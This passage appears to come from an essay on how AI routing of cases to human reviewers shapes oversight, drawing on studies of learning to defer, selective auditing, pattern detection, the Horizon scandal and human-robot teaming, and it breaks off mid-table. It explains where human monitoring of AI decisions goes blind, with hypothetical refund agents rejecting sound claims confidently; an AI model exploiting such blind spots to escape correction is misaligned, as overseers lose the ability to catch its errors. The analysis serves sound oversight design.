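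Suppose 500 claims a day are above that 5% line, and 200 of them have more than a 10% chance of error. A better model then halves the chance of error on every claim. Only those 200 remain above 5%, so the staff's share of the stream falls from 5% to 2%. Under the rule, this is correct because the other 300 claims are no longer worth a clerk's time. But people now see a smaller and less typical sample of the department's claims. If the model still rejects the courier's receipts with 0.99 confidence, the improvement hasn't helped them find out.

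A quota, such as the 500 claims with the lowest scores, stops the sample from shrinking. But the sample still contains only the lowest-confidence claims, and a claim with a score of 0.99 would be included only if the quota covered nearly every claim.

Confidence can also rise without any gain in accuracy. *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident*, a 2022 paper on predicting which students will pass a course, compared a neural network with a random forest, an older method that combines many decision trees. The two had similar accuracy on one type of course, but the neural network was more confident and more of its errors were unknown unknowns. An organisation that switched from the random forest to the neural network would have fewer cases to review and could easily mistake that for progress.

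### When the AI learns from the reviews it schedules

Human reviews often serve as training data, so an AI can fail to learn about cases that people don't see. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, built a mathematical model of a social platform where this happens. They cite Facebook figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts a month per reviewer.

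In the model, the AI decides whether to keep up or remove each new post and whether to admit it to a queue for human review. Whenever a reviewer is free, the AI schedules one of the waiting posts. The AI knows the type of each post, such as text or video, but only a reviewer can find out whether a particular post is harmful. A review corrects the decision on that post and adds to the AI's data about posts of the same type.

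Suppose first that the AI already knows how harmful each type of post is on average. It can then apply the better blanket decision to each type, so it loses only on the exceptions. The value of reviewing a post is the expected loss from these exceptions multiplied by how long the post would stay relevant. Lykouris and Weng's basic algorithm admits a post for review if this value, after scaling, is at least the number of posts of its type already waiting. It then schedules reviews for the type with the longest queue, adjusted for how quickly people can review that type.

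An AI that does not yet know how harmful each type is needs some way to learn. A standard approach, called optimism, is to assume that reviewing each type is as valuable as the data so far allow. With few reviews of a type, the data still allow a high value, so the AI sends people more of it to review, and its estimate improves.

Lykouris and Weng prove that this approach can fail. In their example, half of all text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but text posts stay relevant for 96 times as long. Even if reviewing a video were certain to prevent the greatest possible harm, it would be worth only one forty-eighth as much as reviewing a typical text post. A backlog of text posts builds up before the first video arrives, and the text queue stays longer, so the software always schedules a text post. Nobody ever reviews a video, with a probability of at least 1 − 2/*T*, where *T* is the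 number of time periods. Because the AI has no data about videos, its estimate of their harm stays at zero and it leaves them all up. The researchers also simulated a similar platform for 100,000 periods. About 38,000 videos would have arrived in that time, and people reviewed none.

Each scheduling decision in this example was reasonable, because the next text post was a better use of the reviewer's time than the next video. The mistake was in the series as a whole, which meant the AI never learned about 40% of the later posts in the simulation.

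To fix this, Lykouris and Weng add a second queue for posts that people review to gain information. A post can enter this queue if the reviews so far leave real doubt about whether its type is harmful or benign on average. The queue holds only one post at a time, so it cannot overwhelm the reviewers, but they always review that post first. The number of posts that need this review grows only with the logarithm of *T*, so they take up a shrinking share of the reviewers' time. In the simulation, the AI with the second queue learned early that videos were harmful.

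The remedy might not catch the fault in the refund department. In Lykouris and Weng's model, the AI's certainty is based on the number of human reviews, so it can't be certain about videos until people have reviewed some. The refund agents can give a score of 0.99 without any such reviews. The remedy also depends on how the software sorts cases into types. If it groups the courier's new receipts with the old ones, thousands of correct decisions about old receipts will make the new ones look safe. Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers are always right and that the harmfulness of each type doesn't change, and they leave it to later work to relax both assumptions.

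The second queue also exists to train the AI. Once the AI's estimate for videos is firm enough, the queue stops sending them to reviewers, whether or not the reviewers have learned anything about what is on the platform.

### Forty sound purchases

In the courier example, an auditor could at least recognise the wrong decisions that customers suffer. Suppose instead that a manufacturer buys forty kinds of part and uses a separate AI agent to choose the supplier of each. Every agent has the same sensible instruction, to pick the cheapest supplier that passes checks on quality, delivery and finances. One factory then expands and cuts its prices, and agents switch to it one after another until it supplies thirty of the forty parts.

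Suppose every factory has a 2% chance of shutting down in a given year. An agent that switches factories then adds no risk to its own part. The expected number of parts lost is 0.8 a year whether the company's forty parts come from forty factories or thirty of them come from one. But the chance of losing thirty parts in the same year rises from practically zero with forty independent factories to 2% when one factory supplies thirty parts. If the company could find substitutes for one or two missing parts but not for thirty, it has taken on a serious risk without any agent making a mistake.

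No router that judges orders one at a time would escalate this. Each agent is right to be confident, because its choice is correct by the standard in its instructions. A purchasing manager would approve the order too, so routing it to a person could not improve the decision. The harm depends on how many other orders go to the same factory, which is not a fact about any one order. Learning to defer has the same limitation, because its objective adds up losses case by case.

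Auditing orders one at a time would not help either. The chance of catching at least one wrong decision in *n* audits is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *p* is the share of decisions that are wrong. Here *p* is zero, so the chance is zero for any number of audits. A random sample of ten of the forty orders would typically include seven or eight from the same factory, but auditors who only check whether each order was right would approve all ten. To see the pattern, they would have to compare the orders or count them by factory. Auditors would likewise have to compare refund decisions to see that the agents refuse requests in fluent and halting English at different rates.

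### Is the router to blame?

A defender of machine allocation could reply that the courier's receipts show only what happens with a bad router. A good router would give unfamiliar receipts a low score and send them to staff.

Better design makes a large difference. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) tested an AI system for credit decisions on 23,000 benchmark cases. In about 16% of them, sources the system needed had failed to respond, and the right course was to escalate. A simple version of the system decided 55.1% of these cases anyway. Adding a layer to judge the evidence and recover from gaps in it cut this to 6.5%, which is still more than 200 cases. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, a better-tuned system also let far fewer errors through, but it left more cases for people to decide.

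Even if every case sent to human review belongs there, there may be too few people to review them all. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models an AI whose reliability drifts over time and whose reviewers have limited capacity. Beyond a certain combination of workload and drift, no routing policy can meet the safety standard without the review queue growing forever.

Even a router that is close to the best possible by its own measure can miss the courier's receipts. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) designed an algorithm that uses expert reviews to learn how accurate a language model is at each level of confidence. They point out that a router can overestimate the model's accuracy at a level early on and stop sending those cases to experts, which cuts off the feedback that would correct it. Their algorithm avoids this by treating each level as unreliable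 until there is enough evidence that it isn't. But it bases its decisions on the confidence level and the length of the queue, not the content of the case. In the refund department, it could learn that the agents are right about 99% of the time at a confidence score of 0.99. On that evidence, it would be reasonable to leave those claims with the agents, including the courier's.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) offers perhaps the best answer to the charge that routing hides errors. Its method sends human auditors every decision below a confidence threshold and a random selection of those above it. When auditors find an error above the threshold, the method counts it as many errors, to account for those nobody checked, and raises the threshold sharply. When they find one below, it lowers the threshold slightly. An organisation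 sets a target for the share of errors that escape review, and the method keeps the actual share close to it in the long run. This guarantee holds however unreliable the confidence scores are, provided the auditors recognise every error they see.

The guarantee is weaker when errors are rare. With a spot-check rate of 1%, the guaranteed margin around the target is more than 100 divided by the total number of errors. Shrinking the margin to one percentage point takes over 10,000 errors, which is more than forty days at the refund agents' 250 errors a day. The guarantee also applies only to the overall share of errors that escape. If the target is 10% and 100 out of 1,000 errors escape, the method has met the target, even if all 100 involve customers of one courier.

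The defender is still mostly right about the courier's receipts. An organisation can add random checks without giving up machine allocation, though this takes some labour. Human-led delegation can hide errors in the same way, as when a manager lets the agents settle every claim under $50. The problem is that nobody checks the cases the agents keep, whoever decided which ones those were. But people can't judge a router's quality from the cases it routes, even if the router is good.

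A perfect judge of single orders would have approved all forty purchases, so the router isn't to blame. The company could add a rule about totals that software could easily apply, such as requiring a person to approve any order that would take one factory's share above 40%. But somebody would first have to realise that the parts might all come from the same factory, and nothing in the individual orders would suggest this.

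## Can people who see one case at a time notice a pattern?

People who take cases one at a time often miss a pattern in them, even when they see every case. The best evidence comes from experiments on unequal pay, in which some people read evidence of the inequality piece by piece and others saw it all at once. The results support the second premise, that noticing systemic problems takes knowledge of the cases a person wasn't sent, but they also suggest that handling those cases may not give a person that knowledge. They count against the fourth premise, because people can see a pattern in a good table that they miss in direct experience. The experiments didn't involve AI, so they apply to AI allocation only by analogy.

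### The same salaries in two formats

The social psychologist Faye Crosby illustrated the difficulty with the example of a man and a woman whose employer pays them very different salaries. Suppose the company sets pay by job level, seniority, education and a rating for motivation. If the two differ even slightly on one of these, nobody can tell for certain whether the pay gap has to do with gender. An observer needs to see many men and women before such differences stop being a convincing explanation.

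*Perceiving Subtle Sexism* (2007), by the legal scholar Deborah Brake, describes a 1986 experiment by Crosby and colleagues in which male college students read about a company and judged whether it discriminated against women. Those who received the material case by case perceived less discrimination than those who received it all together. Crosby's explanation was that people who read one case at a time think of a plausible, legitimate reason for each, even when the reasons are implausible taken together. She thought this happens whatever a person's conscious views about gender.

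Other studies used an invented company that discriminated in all ten of its departments. Gilbert's *Women acknowledge presence of workplace discrimination; rarely believe it applies to them* reports that half the students saw everyone's sex, performance and salary in one large table, while the other half saw the same data one department at a time. The students who saw the large table were much more likely to spot the discrimination.

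By the end, the second group had seen every department's figures with nothing filtered out, just as a clerk in a refund department without AI might in time see every kind of claim. But to compare the departments, they had to remember ten sets of figures.

People can notice some kinds of unfairness without the full table. In *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination* (1994), participants again saw qualifications and salaries in ten departments, and either the women or the men earned too little for their qualifications. Participants easily noticed when the better-qualified group in a department had the lower salary. They found it harder to notice discrimination when the better-qualified group had the higher salary but the gap was the wrong size. For example, the men in a department might be only slightly better qualified but earn twice as much.

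Similarly, a refund clerk might notice that the agents refused a claim with a receipt and paid one without, if both came up on the same morning. But if the agents refused 9% of claims when 6% would be fair, there would be no such contradiction to notice.

In *Detecting Salary Discrimination Against Male and Female Managers*, Rutte and Messick (1996) ran two more experiments with ten departments and found that both the amount of information and its format affected how fair people thought the salaries were. They suggest two possible causes, how people take in the figures and how people explain them.

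These were short exercises with invented companies, and the researchers asked participants to judge fairness. Clerks who settle claims aren't asked to do that, which should make them less likely to notice a pattern. But they have months to notice one, and colleagues to talk to.

But long experience doesn't guarantee that people will see a pattern. Gilbert also describes research by Crosby in the 1980s with 182 men and 163 women of similar age, training and job level. The women earned significantly less on average, and most of them considered sex discrimination a serious social problem, but only 13 of them thought they were underpaid along with other women. The format of the information can't be the only reason they missed the pattern, since people also dislike seeing themselves as victims or thinking badly of their colleagues.

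### How many claims would a clerk have to read?

Patterns are hard to notice partly because one person may see too few cases to tell a pattern from chance. Suppose the agents refuse 6% of refund claims written in fluent English and 9% of equally sound claims written in halting English. A clerk who reads 50 of each should expect three refusals in the first group and four or five in the second. With so few claims, chance alone typically moves the difference between the two rates by about five percentage points, more than the three-point gap the clerk would need to notice.

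The usual formula for the number of claims needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a standard statistical test, is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two refusal rates, 1.96 is the usual standard for ruling out chance, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80%. The formula gives about 1,200 claims of each kind, or 2,400 in all. Even if half the claims were in halting English, a clerk in the old department, who handled fifty a day, would need almost ten weeks to read that many and would have to keep a tally. The department received that many in little more than a day.

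So a clerk who lost access to the ordinary claims when the agents arrived was not much less able to see this fault. With or without that access, someone would have to think of making a count.

### Detecting a fault and suspecting one

People who review one case at a time can still find bad decisions. *On Bias in Detecting Bias* (Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, 2026) separates two things that determine how many they find: their ability to tell biased decisions from fair ones, called sensitivity, and their readiness to suspect bias, called response bias. The distinction comes from signal detection theory.

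The theory treats each case as giving the observer some amount of evidence. Fair and biased cases both vary, but biased ones give more evidence on average, and the distance between the two averages is the sensitivity, *d′*. The observer flags a case if the evidence exceeds a criterion, *c*. If both kinds of evidence follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one, and *c* is measured from the midpoint between the averages, then

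$$P(\text{flag}\mid\text{biased})=\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{2}-c\right),\qquad P(\text{flag}\mid\text{fair})=\Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2}-c\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. With *d′* at 2 and *c* at 0, a reviewer flags 84% of the biased decisions and 16% of the fair ones. If the same reviewer becomes more reluctant to suspect anything and *c* rises to 1, the figures fall to 50% and 2%. The reviewer is no worse at telling the two apart but now misses half of the biased decisions.

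In most of Jakob and colleagues' five studies, participants helped review pay decisions at a large company. They learned a rule that used three performance scores to determine who deserved a raise. They then saw employees one at a time, each with a name, portrait, scores and pay decision, and flagged any decision they suspected of bias. Some decisions broke the rule by denying a deserved raise or granting an undeserved one.

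Participants perceived more discrimination when a decision did harm and when it matched their idea of typical discrimination. Harm had a small effect on how well they could tell discriminatory decisions from fair ones (sensitivity) and a large effect on how readily they called a decision discriminatory (response bias). Expectations about typical victims also affected response bias. If refund clerks judge in the same way, they will question a refusal that hurts a customer more readily than a payment the agents should have refused. They will also be less suspicious of an unfamiliar fault, such as the one with the courier's receipts, than of a familiar one.

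The task also tested only real-time oversight of single decisions. A decision that followed the rule counted as fair by definition, so participants could succeed by checking each employee against the rule. If the rule itself disadvantaged one group, or if the company used its permitted discretion to apply the rule more strictly to some people, a reviewer who made no mistakes would have flagged nothing. Jakob and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in ordinary life, where someone may see an official treat an immigrant rudely without knowing how that official treats everyone else.

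### What a filtered stream does to judgement

A router also changes how often people see problems. A refund clerk who finds an error in every third or fourth routed claim finds one in every forty claims after moving to a random audit.

Research on visual search suggests that errors are harder to catch when they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures of objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. After later experiments, Wolfe's laboratory attributed most of this prevalence effect to a change in how much evidence people need before they report a target, rather than to a loss of ability to tell targets from other objects. People who rarely find a target come to need more evidence. When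 almost every picture contains a target, they need less and report targets that aren't there.

This effect should help clerks catch more errors when the AI removes the clear cases, because errors are more common in what remains, though clerks may also overturn some sound decisions. Auditors checking a random sample have to find rare errors among mostly dull claims, and people search worst under those conditions. That makes the earlier assumption that auditors recognise only half of the errors they see more plausible. But we can't assume the 30% figure applies to them, because finding a tool in a picture is a quick perceptual task, while reading a claim is slower and more deliberate.

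When errors are rare, overseers also have less reason to look carefully. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee an AI as it becomes more reliable. This incentive problem would remain even if reviewers had perfect eyesight and judgement.

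Knowing that an AI has filtered the cases can also affect how accurately people judge them. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues (2022) gave people wildlife-camera photographs that an AI had deferred to them. The researchers varied whether participants knew about the deferral and whether they saw the AI's prediction. Participants were significantly more accurate when they knew that the AI had deferred but did not see its prediction. In Hemmer and colleagues' experiment with noisy images, by contrast, knowing about the delegation made no difference. The effect may therefore depend on the task or the wording of the message.

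An organisation could apply Bondi and colleagues' finding immediately by marking claims the agents were unsure about and hiding the agents' provisional decisions on them. Clerks would probably judge those claims better. But they would learn nothing from the marks about the unmarked claims, and might reasonably infer that those had no problems.

### When a total hides the fault

Even if tables reveal patterns much better than casework does, totals can mislead a manager who leaves the cases to the agents. In the invented figures below, the refund agents refuse exactly 9% of claims in fluent English and 9% of claims in halting English.

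| Type of claim | Refused, fluent English | Refused, halting English |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 20 of 500 (4%) | 42 of 700 (6%) |
| Electronics | 70 of 500 (14%) | 48 of 300 (16%) |
| All claims | 90 of 1,000 (9%) | 90 of 1,000 (9%) |

Within each type of claim, the agents more often refuse people who write halting English. The totals are equal because a larger share of those customers' claims are for clothing, and the agents seldom refuse clothing claims. A manager whose dashboard showed only the bottom row would conclude that the agents treated both groups alike.

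Overall figures can also mislead. Those for graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in autumn 1973 appeared to show bias against women. But women had tended to apply to departments that were harder for anyone to enter. Few departments admitted significantly more or fewer women than expected, and about as many of these seemed to favour women as men. An analysis that accounted for department found a small but statistically significant bias in favour of women.

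The Berkeley analysts corrected the misleading total by breaking the data down by department. They didn't need to read thousands of applications, but they did need to know how the work was organised, specifically that each department made its own decisions, which the totals didn't show.

Choosing the categories is harder when the relevant one isn't in the database. Software can count refunds by product because every claim has a product code. It has no field for "written in halting English" or "courier changed its receipts" until somebody realises these might matter. People often get such ideas from reading individual cases. A clerk who sees two odd rejections involving the same courier can't establish a pattern from them, but has reason to ask for a count.

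Reading cases is therefore a good way to find out which groups to compare, but a dashboard is better for measuring the difference between them. Gaube and colleagues say effective oversight is often divided among several people in this way, with operators monitoring single outputs, experts reviewing borderline cases and developers analysing the system's behaviour over time. They also suggest that a compliance officer might monitor communication between front-line operators and developers. In the refund department, a clerk's suspicion is of little use unless it reaches someone who can count the cases.

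So a dashboard works best for faults that somebody has anticipated and for which the organisation records the right data. The fourth premise is much stronger for new faults. Summaries that an AI agent writes about its own work raise further problems because the agent chooses what to include.

### When everyone knows what the AI knows

Suspicions are also more useful if different people have different ones. In *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) used a mathematical model, experiments and a simulation to show that advice from an AI made individuals more accurate but also made their choices more alike. It also reduced their "unique human knowledge", meaning what people know that the AI does not.

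This can make a group less accurate even when each member becomes more accurate. Suppose five clerks judge a claim independently, and each is right 70% of the time. A majority vote will be right about 84% of the time, because the clerks' separate mistakes tend to cancel out. If all five instead follow an AI that is right 80% of the time, each clerk improves by ten percentage points, but the vote is right only 80% of the time because they all make the same mistakes.

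Real people don't follow advice so uniformly, but when Fügener and colleagues simulated groups from their experimental data, the groups with AI assistance were far less effective than those without it. Personalising the advice helped both individuals and groups.

The study is about advice, not allocation, and its participants were answering questions rather than looking for patterns. It is relevant to the fourth premise when all the staff read the same AI-written summary. If that summary presents the courier's receipts as forgeries, six clerks are no more likely than one to question it. Clerks may stay more independent if the AI routes claims to them without advice, since each still forms a separate judgement. But if they all receive only low-confidence claims, none of them will know anything about the other claims that their colleagues don't.

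### Who connects the cases?

Outside the laboratory, people often lack a table that would show them the pattern. Brake observes that employees usually know their own pay and perhaps a few colleagues', but seldom see figures for the whole organisation until a lawsuit forces the employer to disclose them. Lilly Ledbetter worked at a Goodyear tyre plant for decades before she learned from an anonymous note that the company had been underpaying her for years, according to *Senate Hearing 110-802*. In 2007 the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that the 180-day period for bringing a claim began with each discriminatory pay decision. In effect, employees had to recognise discrimination from individual pay decisions, although people in the experiments could often see it only in a table.

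The Horizon scandal at the UK Post Office was a much larger failure to connect cases, though no AI allocated the work. Horizon was Fujitsu accounting software that the Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. Bugs could make it look as if money was missing from a branch when none was. The Post Office held subpostmasters, the mostly self-employed people who ran the branches, responsible for the shortfalls.

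Each shortfall seemed to involve only one branch and one person, who had presumably been careless or dishonest. Many subpostmasters later recalled that helpline staff had told them nobody else was having such problems. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures, and the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions. Each court could explain the case in front of it as theft, much as the students who read about one department at a time could find an ordinary explanation for each.

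It was mainly the subpostmasters who connected the cases, with help from journalists. Alan Bates, who lost his branch in Wales in 2003, looked for others with the same experience. In 2009 the trade magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters, and Bates founded a campaign group with others. Eventually 555 people sued the Post Office together, and in December 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. In 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds of convictions at once.

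The scandal supports the second premise for the subpostmasters. Someone who knew only one branch could not tell a software fault from a mistake at the till, but comparing branches made the difference visible. The scandal is much weaker evidence that better information at the top would have been enough. The Post Office knew how many people it was prosecuting, and Fujitsu's engineers kept a log of known errors. By 2010, staff from both organisations had discussed a bug that affected about sixty branches, yet the prosecutions continued for years afterwards.

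In Jakob and colleagues' terms, the Post Office's managers had the evidence but set a very high criterion for suspecting the software. A dashboard of shortfalls by branch would not by itself have lowered that criterion, since a manager who was sure that Horizon worked could have read a rising total as a rise in theft. The people who suspected the software had lost their savings or their freedom, which gave them strong reasons to find one another. Customers who each lose a $40 refund because of a courier's receipt have much less reason to look for others like them.

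## Do people lose track of the team when a machine assigns the work?

People probably lose track of the team to some extent, but the evidence is limited. In the most direct experiment, people building a Lego model with a robot knew less about what their team had done when software assigned all the jobs than when they assigned the jobs themselves. But only 20 people took part, and each worked for a few minutes. Older research on cockpits, drones and power plants gives conflicting results.

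These experiments are mainly relevant to the third premise, that accurate routing does not preserve people's knowledge of the work they aren't sent. They provide little evidence about the first premise, that the allocator determines what people see, because participants could usually see the whole job no matter who or what assigned it.

### Building Lego with a robot

In *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors*, Gombolay, Bair and colleagues (2017) formed teams of a participant, a wheeled robot and an experimenter who played a human assistant. Each team had to build a Lego model from eight kits of parts. Fetching a kit meant collecting it from a station, checking it and carrying it to the building area. The people could fetch kits or build them, but the robot could only fetch.

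Two kits were already in place at the start, which left six to fetch and eight to build. No two team members could use the same station at once, and the team had to finish each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it. Factories have similar rules, which make planning hard because a poor plan leaves people waiting for each other.

The researchers varied who decided which team member did each job. Some participants assigned every job (human-led delegation). Others picked their own jobs and left the robot to divide the rest between itself and the assistant. For the remaining participants, the robot assigned everything (machine allocation). The robot's planning was done by a scheduling program called Tercio. In all three groups, Tercio also set the order of the jobs and prompted people to start each one, so that the groups would differ only in who assigned the jobs.

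All the participants then had three minutes to study the finished schedule before the team started work.

### Stopping the work to ask questions

About 200 seconds later, the experimenter stopped the team and gave the participant a questionnaire. This was a version of the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, which Endsley developed in the 1980s for pilots. In the original test, the experimenter blanks the displays of a flight simulator, so the pilot has to answer questions about the state of the aircraft from memory.

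The Lego builders didn't know the questions were coming, because the researchers wanted them to concentrate on the work rather than prepare for a test. The researchers asked the questions only once and then ended the session, because interruptions can harm the work that follows them.

Five of the questions had right and wrong answers. Participants had to say what each team member was doing at that moment, what each had just done, which jobs each had finished, and which jobs each would do later. They also had to say who would do the remaining jobs if the team lost one of its leaders.

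The researchers scored the answers by counting errors:

$$\text{errors}=\sum_{a}\Big(\lvert R_a\setminus C_a\rvert+\lvert C_a\setminus R_a\rvert\Big)$$

The sum runs over the three team members. For each member *a*, *R* is the set of jobs the participant named and *C* is the correct set. The first term counts jobs the participant named wrongly, and the second counts jobs the participant left out.

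Suppose the participant is building kit B, the assistant is fetching kit E and the robot is idle. The participant answers correctly about their own job, but thinks the assistant is building kit A and the robot is fetching kit F. The answer about the assistant has two errors because it includes a wrong job and omits the right one. The answer about the robot has one error, so the total score is three, where zero is perfect.

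### What the participants knew

The table gives the average number of errors on the two questions for which the researchers found significant differences.

| Who assigned the jobs | Errors about current jobs | Errors about finished jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Participant assigned all of them | 1.00 | 3.38 |
| Participant chose own jobs, robot assigned the rest | 0.67 | 6.67 |
| Robot assigned all of them | 2.13 | 7.88 |

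Gombolay and colleagues conclude that people's awareness of their team's actions fell as the robot gained more authority over the schedule. The results for finished jobs fit that conclusion, with participants making more than twice as many errors when the machine allocated the work as when a human led the delegation. The results for current jobs don't show a steady fall in awareness, since participants who shared the planning with the robot made the fewest errors.

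Neither result is secure. Each group had only about seven people, so one or two forgetful participants could have changed the averages a good deal. For finished jobs, the difference between the first and last groups was barely significant (p < 0.0158, against a threshold of 0.0167). The researchers had adjusted that threshold for comparing three groups but not for asking five questions. Neither result would have been significant if they had adjusted for both.

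The researchers report no significant differences in what participants knew about the previous job or future ones. They give no result for the question about losing a leader. Of the five questions, this one is closest to what an overseer needs to know when stepping in.

A simpler explanation is also possible: the groups may have differed because some participants had more time with the plan. Those who assigned all the jobs spent about three minutes doing so, then had the same three minutes as everyone else to study the schedule. They therefore spent about twice as long with the plan as participants whose robot did the planning, and may have remembered it better for that reason alone. Extra reading time might have helped the others just as much.

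If reading time doesn't explain the result, it also gives some support to the fourth premise, that summaries and dashboards don't fully replace lost knowledge. When a machine allocated the work, participants had a complete and accurate schedule in front of them for three minutes, which is more than most managers get. They still knew less about what the team had done than people who had written the plan.

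Participants who had assigned every job rated themselves significantly more confident about the team's current and past activities than either of the other groups did. So people under machine allocation seem to have had some sense that they knew less, which is mildly reassuring, because an overseer who feels out of touch can ask for more information. But confidence wasn't a dependable guide, since participants who shared the planning felt less sure about current jobs than those who did all of it, yet made no more errors.

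### Faster and more popular

People have good reasons to let a machine do the planning. *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, by Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, reports an earlier experiment with much the same set-up, in which 24 people worked under all three arrangements in turn. Planning and building together took an average of 897 seconds when the participant assigned every job, 672 when the participant and robot shared the planning, and 550 when the robot did it all. Most of the saving came from planning, which took the participants more than five minutes and the robot 30 seconds. The teams also built about a minute faster with the robot's plan than with the participant's.

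Participants were most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned all the jobs, and they didn't rate shared planning above full control by the robot on any question. The researchers had expected people to like shared planning best. A few participants disagreed strongly with the majority, including one who called it "soul-sucking" to take the thinking away from workers. Most people were content to let a machine allocate their work, as in Hemmer and colleagues' experiment with noisy images.

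Gombolay and colleagues also counted how often a participant's work was self-contained, as when the same person fetched a kit and then built it. Participants who chose only their own jobs gave themselves more self-contained work than the robot would have in 58% of cases, compared with 38% for those who planned for the whole team. The researchers found this pattern only after the fact and say it needs a new experiment. If it holds, letting people pick their own work may help their overview less than the low error count for current jobs suggests, because people with self-contained work have less need to follow what their colleagues are doing.

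Machine allocation can also affect how well people think the team is doing. In another of the 2017 experiments, the robot varied how busy it kept 18 participants and whether it gave them jobs they liked. The schedules all took about the same time, but participants who were busy with jobs they liked agreed more strongly that the team had worked as fast as possible. In the refund department, a clerk with a steady supply of interesting claims might similarly conclude that the whole department was running well.

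Given their results, Gombolay and colleagues recommend that people keep the main authority over scheduling if they are likely to have to intervene, or if a poor intervention would have serious consequences. Otherwise they see little harm in leaving scheduling to the robot. This advice is sensible for a factory that knows how often its robots fail. It is harder to follow when people might not know that they need to intervene, as when the refund agents confidently reject claims because of a courier's new receipts.

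### Who should switch the automation on?

Engineers were arguing about who should control the division of work long before there were AI agents. Part of the concern came from Bainbridge's irony that automation leaves operators least prepared when they are most needed. She observed that designers automate what they can and leave people to supervise the result and handle the rest. But people can't take over well without knowing the state of the plant, which takes time to learn. In manually run plants, operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A clerk who opens a disputed claim with half a page of summary hasn't had that time to prepare.

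In the 1980s, engineers proposed adaptive automation, in which the machine allocates tasks, as a way to protect operators' awareness. The machine would take over a task when the operator was overloaded and hand it back when the operator had time, which would keep the operator alert.

*A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, a NASA-funded study by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, tested both adaptive automation and adaptable automation, which the operator controls. Students did three tasks on one screen, all similar to a pilot's work. They watched four gauges for faults that an automatic system had missed, turned pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, and used a joystick to hold a drifting circle on a target. Only the joystick task switched between manual and automatic. After each of three 15-minute trials, the screen went blank, as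 in SAGAT, and the students had to recall the readings of five other instruments.

In the first experiment, for half the students, software measured the brain's electrical activity and switched the joystick task on and off to keep engagement steady. The researchers "yoked" each of the other students to a student in the first half, giving both the same switches at the same moments regardless of the yoked student's own brain activity. Both groups had equal amounts of automation, so any difference between them must come from either chance or whether the switching suited the person.

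The second experiment used the same design, but half the students switched the automation on themselves. Pressing a key freed them from the joystick for ten seconds. Their yoked partners got the same periods of automation but couldn't choose when they came.

| Who controlled the switching | Instrument readings recalled | Error in fuel task | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, from the student's brain activity | 68.1% | 159.8 | 58.6 |
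| Nobody (yoked partners) | 60.7% | 146.3 | 63.3 |
| The student | 64.4% | 182.8 | 73.5 |
| Nobody (yoked partners) | 71.1% | 127.7 | 60.5 |

In the first experiment, the groups as a whole did not differ significantly. But students who had scored high on a test of complacency towards automation recalled fewer readings when the switching did not depend on their own brain activity. In the second, students who controlled the automation did worse at the fuel task than their yoked partners and found the work more demanding. They also recalled fewer readings, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

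Bailey and colleagues attribute the second result to the extra task of choosing when to automate. Students had to monitor their own performance to decide when they needed help, which took attention away from the fuel tanks. The ten-second limit probably made this worse, since anyone who wanted a longer rest had to keep pressing the key. Most students used the automation only about 7% of the time.

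In their report, the researchers give workload as the only significant difference between the brain-controlled and student-controlled systems when compared directly. The journal version, *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* (Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, 2006), also reports that students with the brain-controlled system had better awareness of the instruments. Because these two accounts of the same experiments conflict, any effect on awareness is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

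It is clearer that allocating work takes people's time and attention, so human-led delegation has a drawback even if it preserves overview. A manager who spends the morning deciding which claims the agents may settle has less time to look at the claims they have settled. The timing of the allocation may also matter. The Lego builders planned before the work began, and planning seems to have helped them remember it, while the students had to keep making decisions in the middle of their other tasks.

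Adaptive automation has done fairly well by other measures. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined experiments published since 2000 and found that it reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance. That may be enough to justify it in a cockpit, where the pilot can still see all the instruments, but a lighter workload doesn't help clerks notice errors in claims they are never shown.

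### When automation helps people keep watch

Automation that does part of the work can leave people with more attention for the rest. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) had 16 people supervise a simulated drone and a ground vehicle on five-minute missions. Participants identified the drone's targets, helped the ground vehicle past obstacles, answered radio calls and watched a map for icons that moved. During the mission, they also answered questions such as whether a particular sector contained enemy troops.

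In some missions, software took over identifying the targets halfway through. In others, it did so only if the participant had noticed less than half of the moving icons up to that point. In a third set, participants did everything themselves throughout. The results for the second half of the missions were:

| Target identification | Moving icons noticed | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
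| Participant throughout | 22.6% | 29.7% |
| Software took over halfway | 42.9% | 58.2% |
| Software took over if the participant was missing icons | 57.8% | 65.6% |

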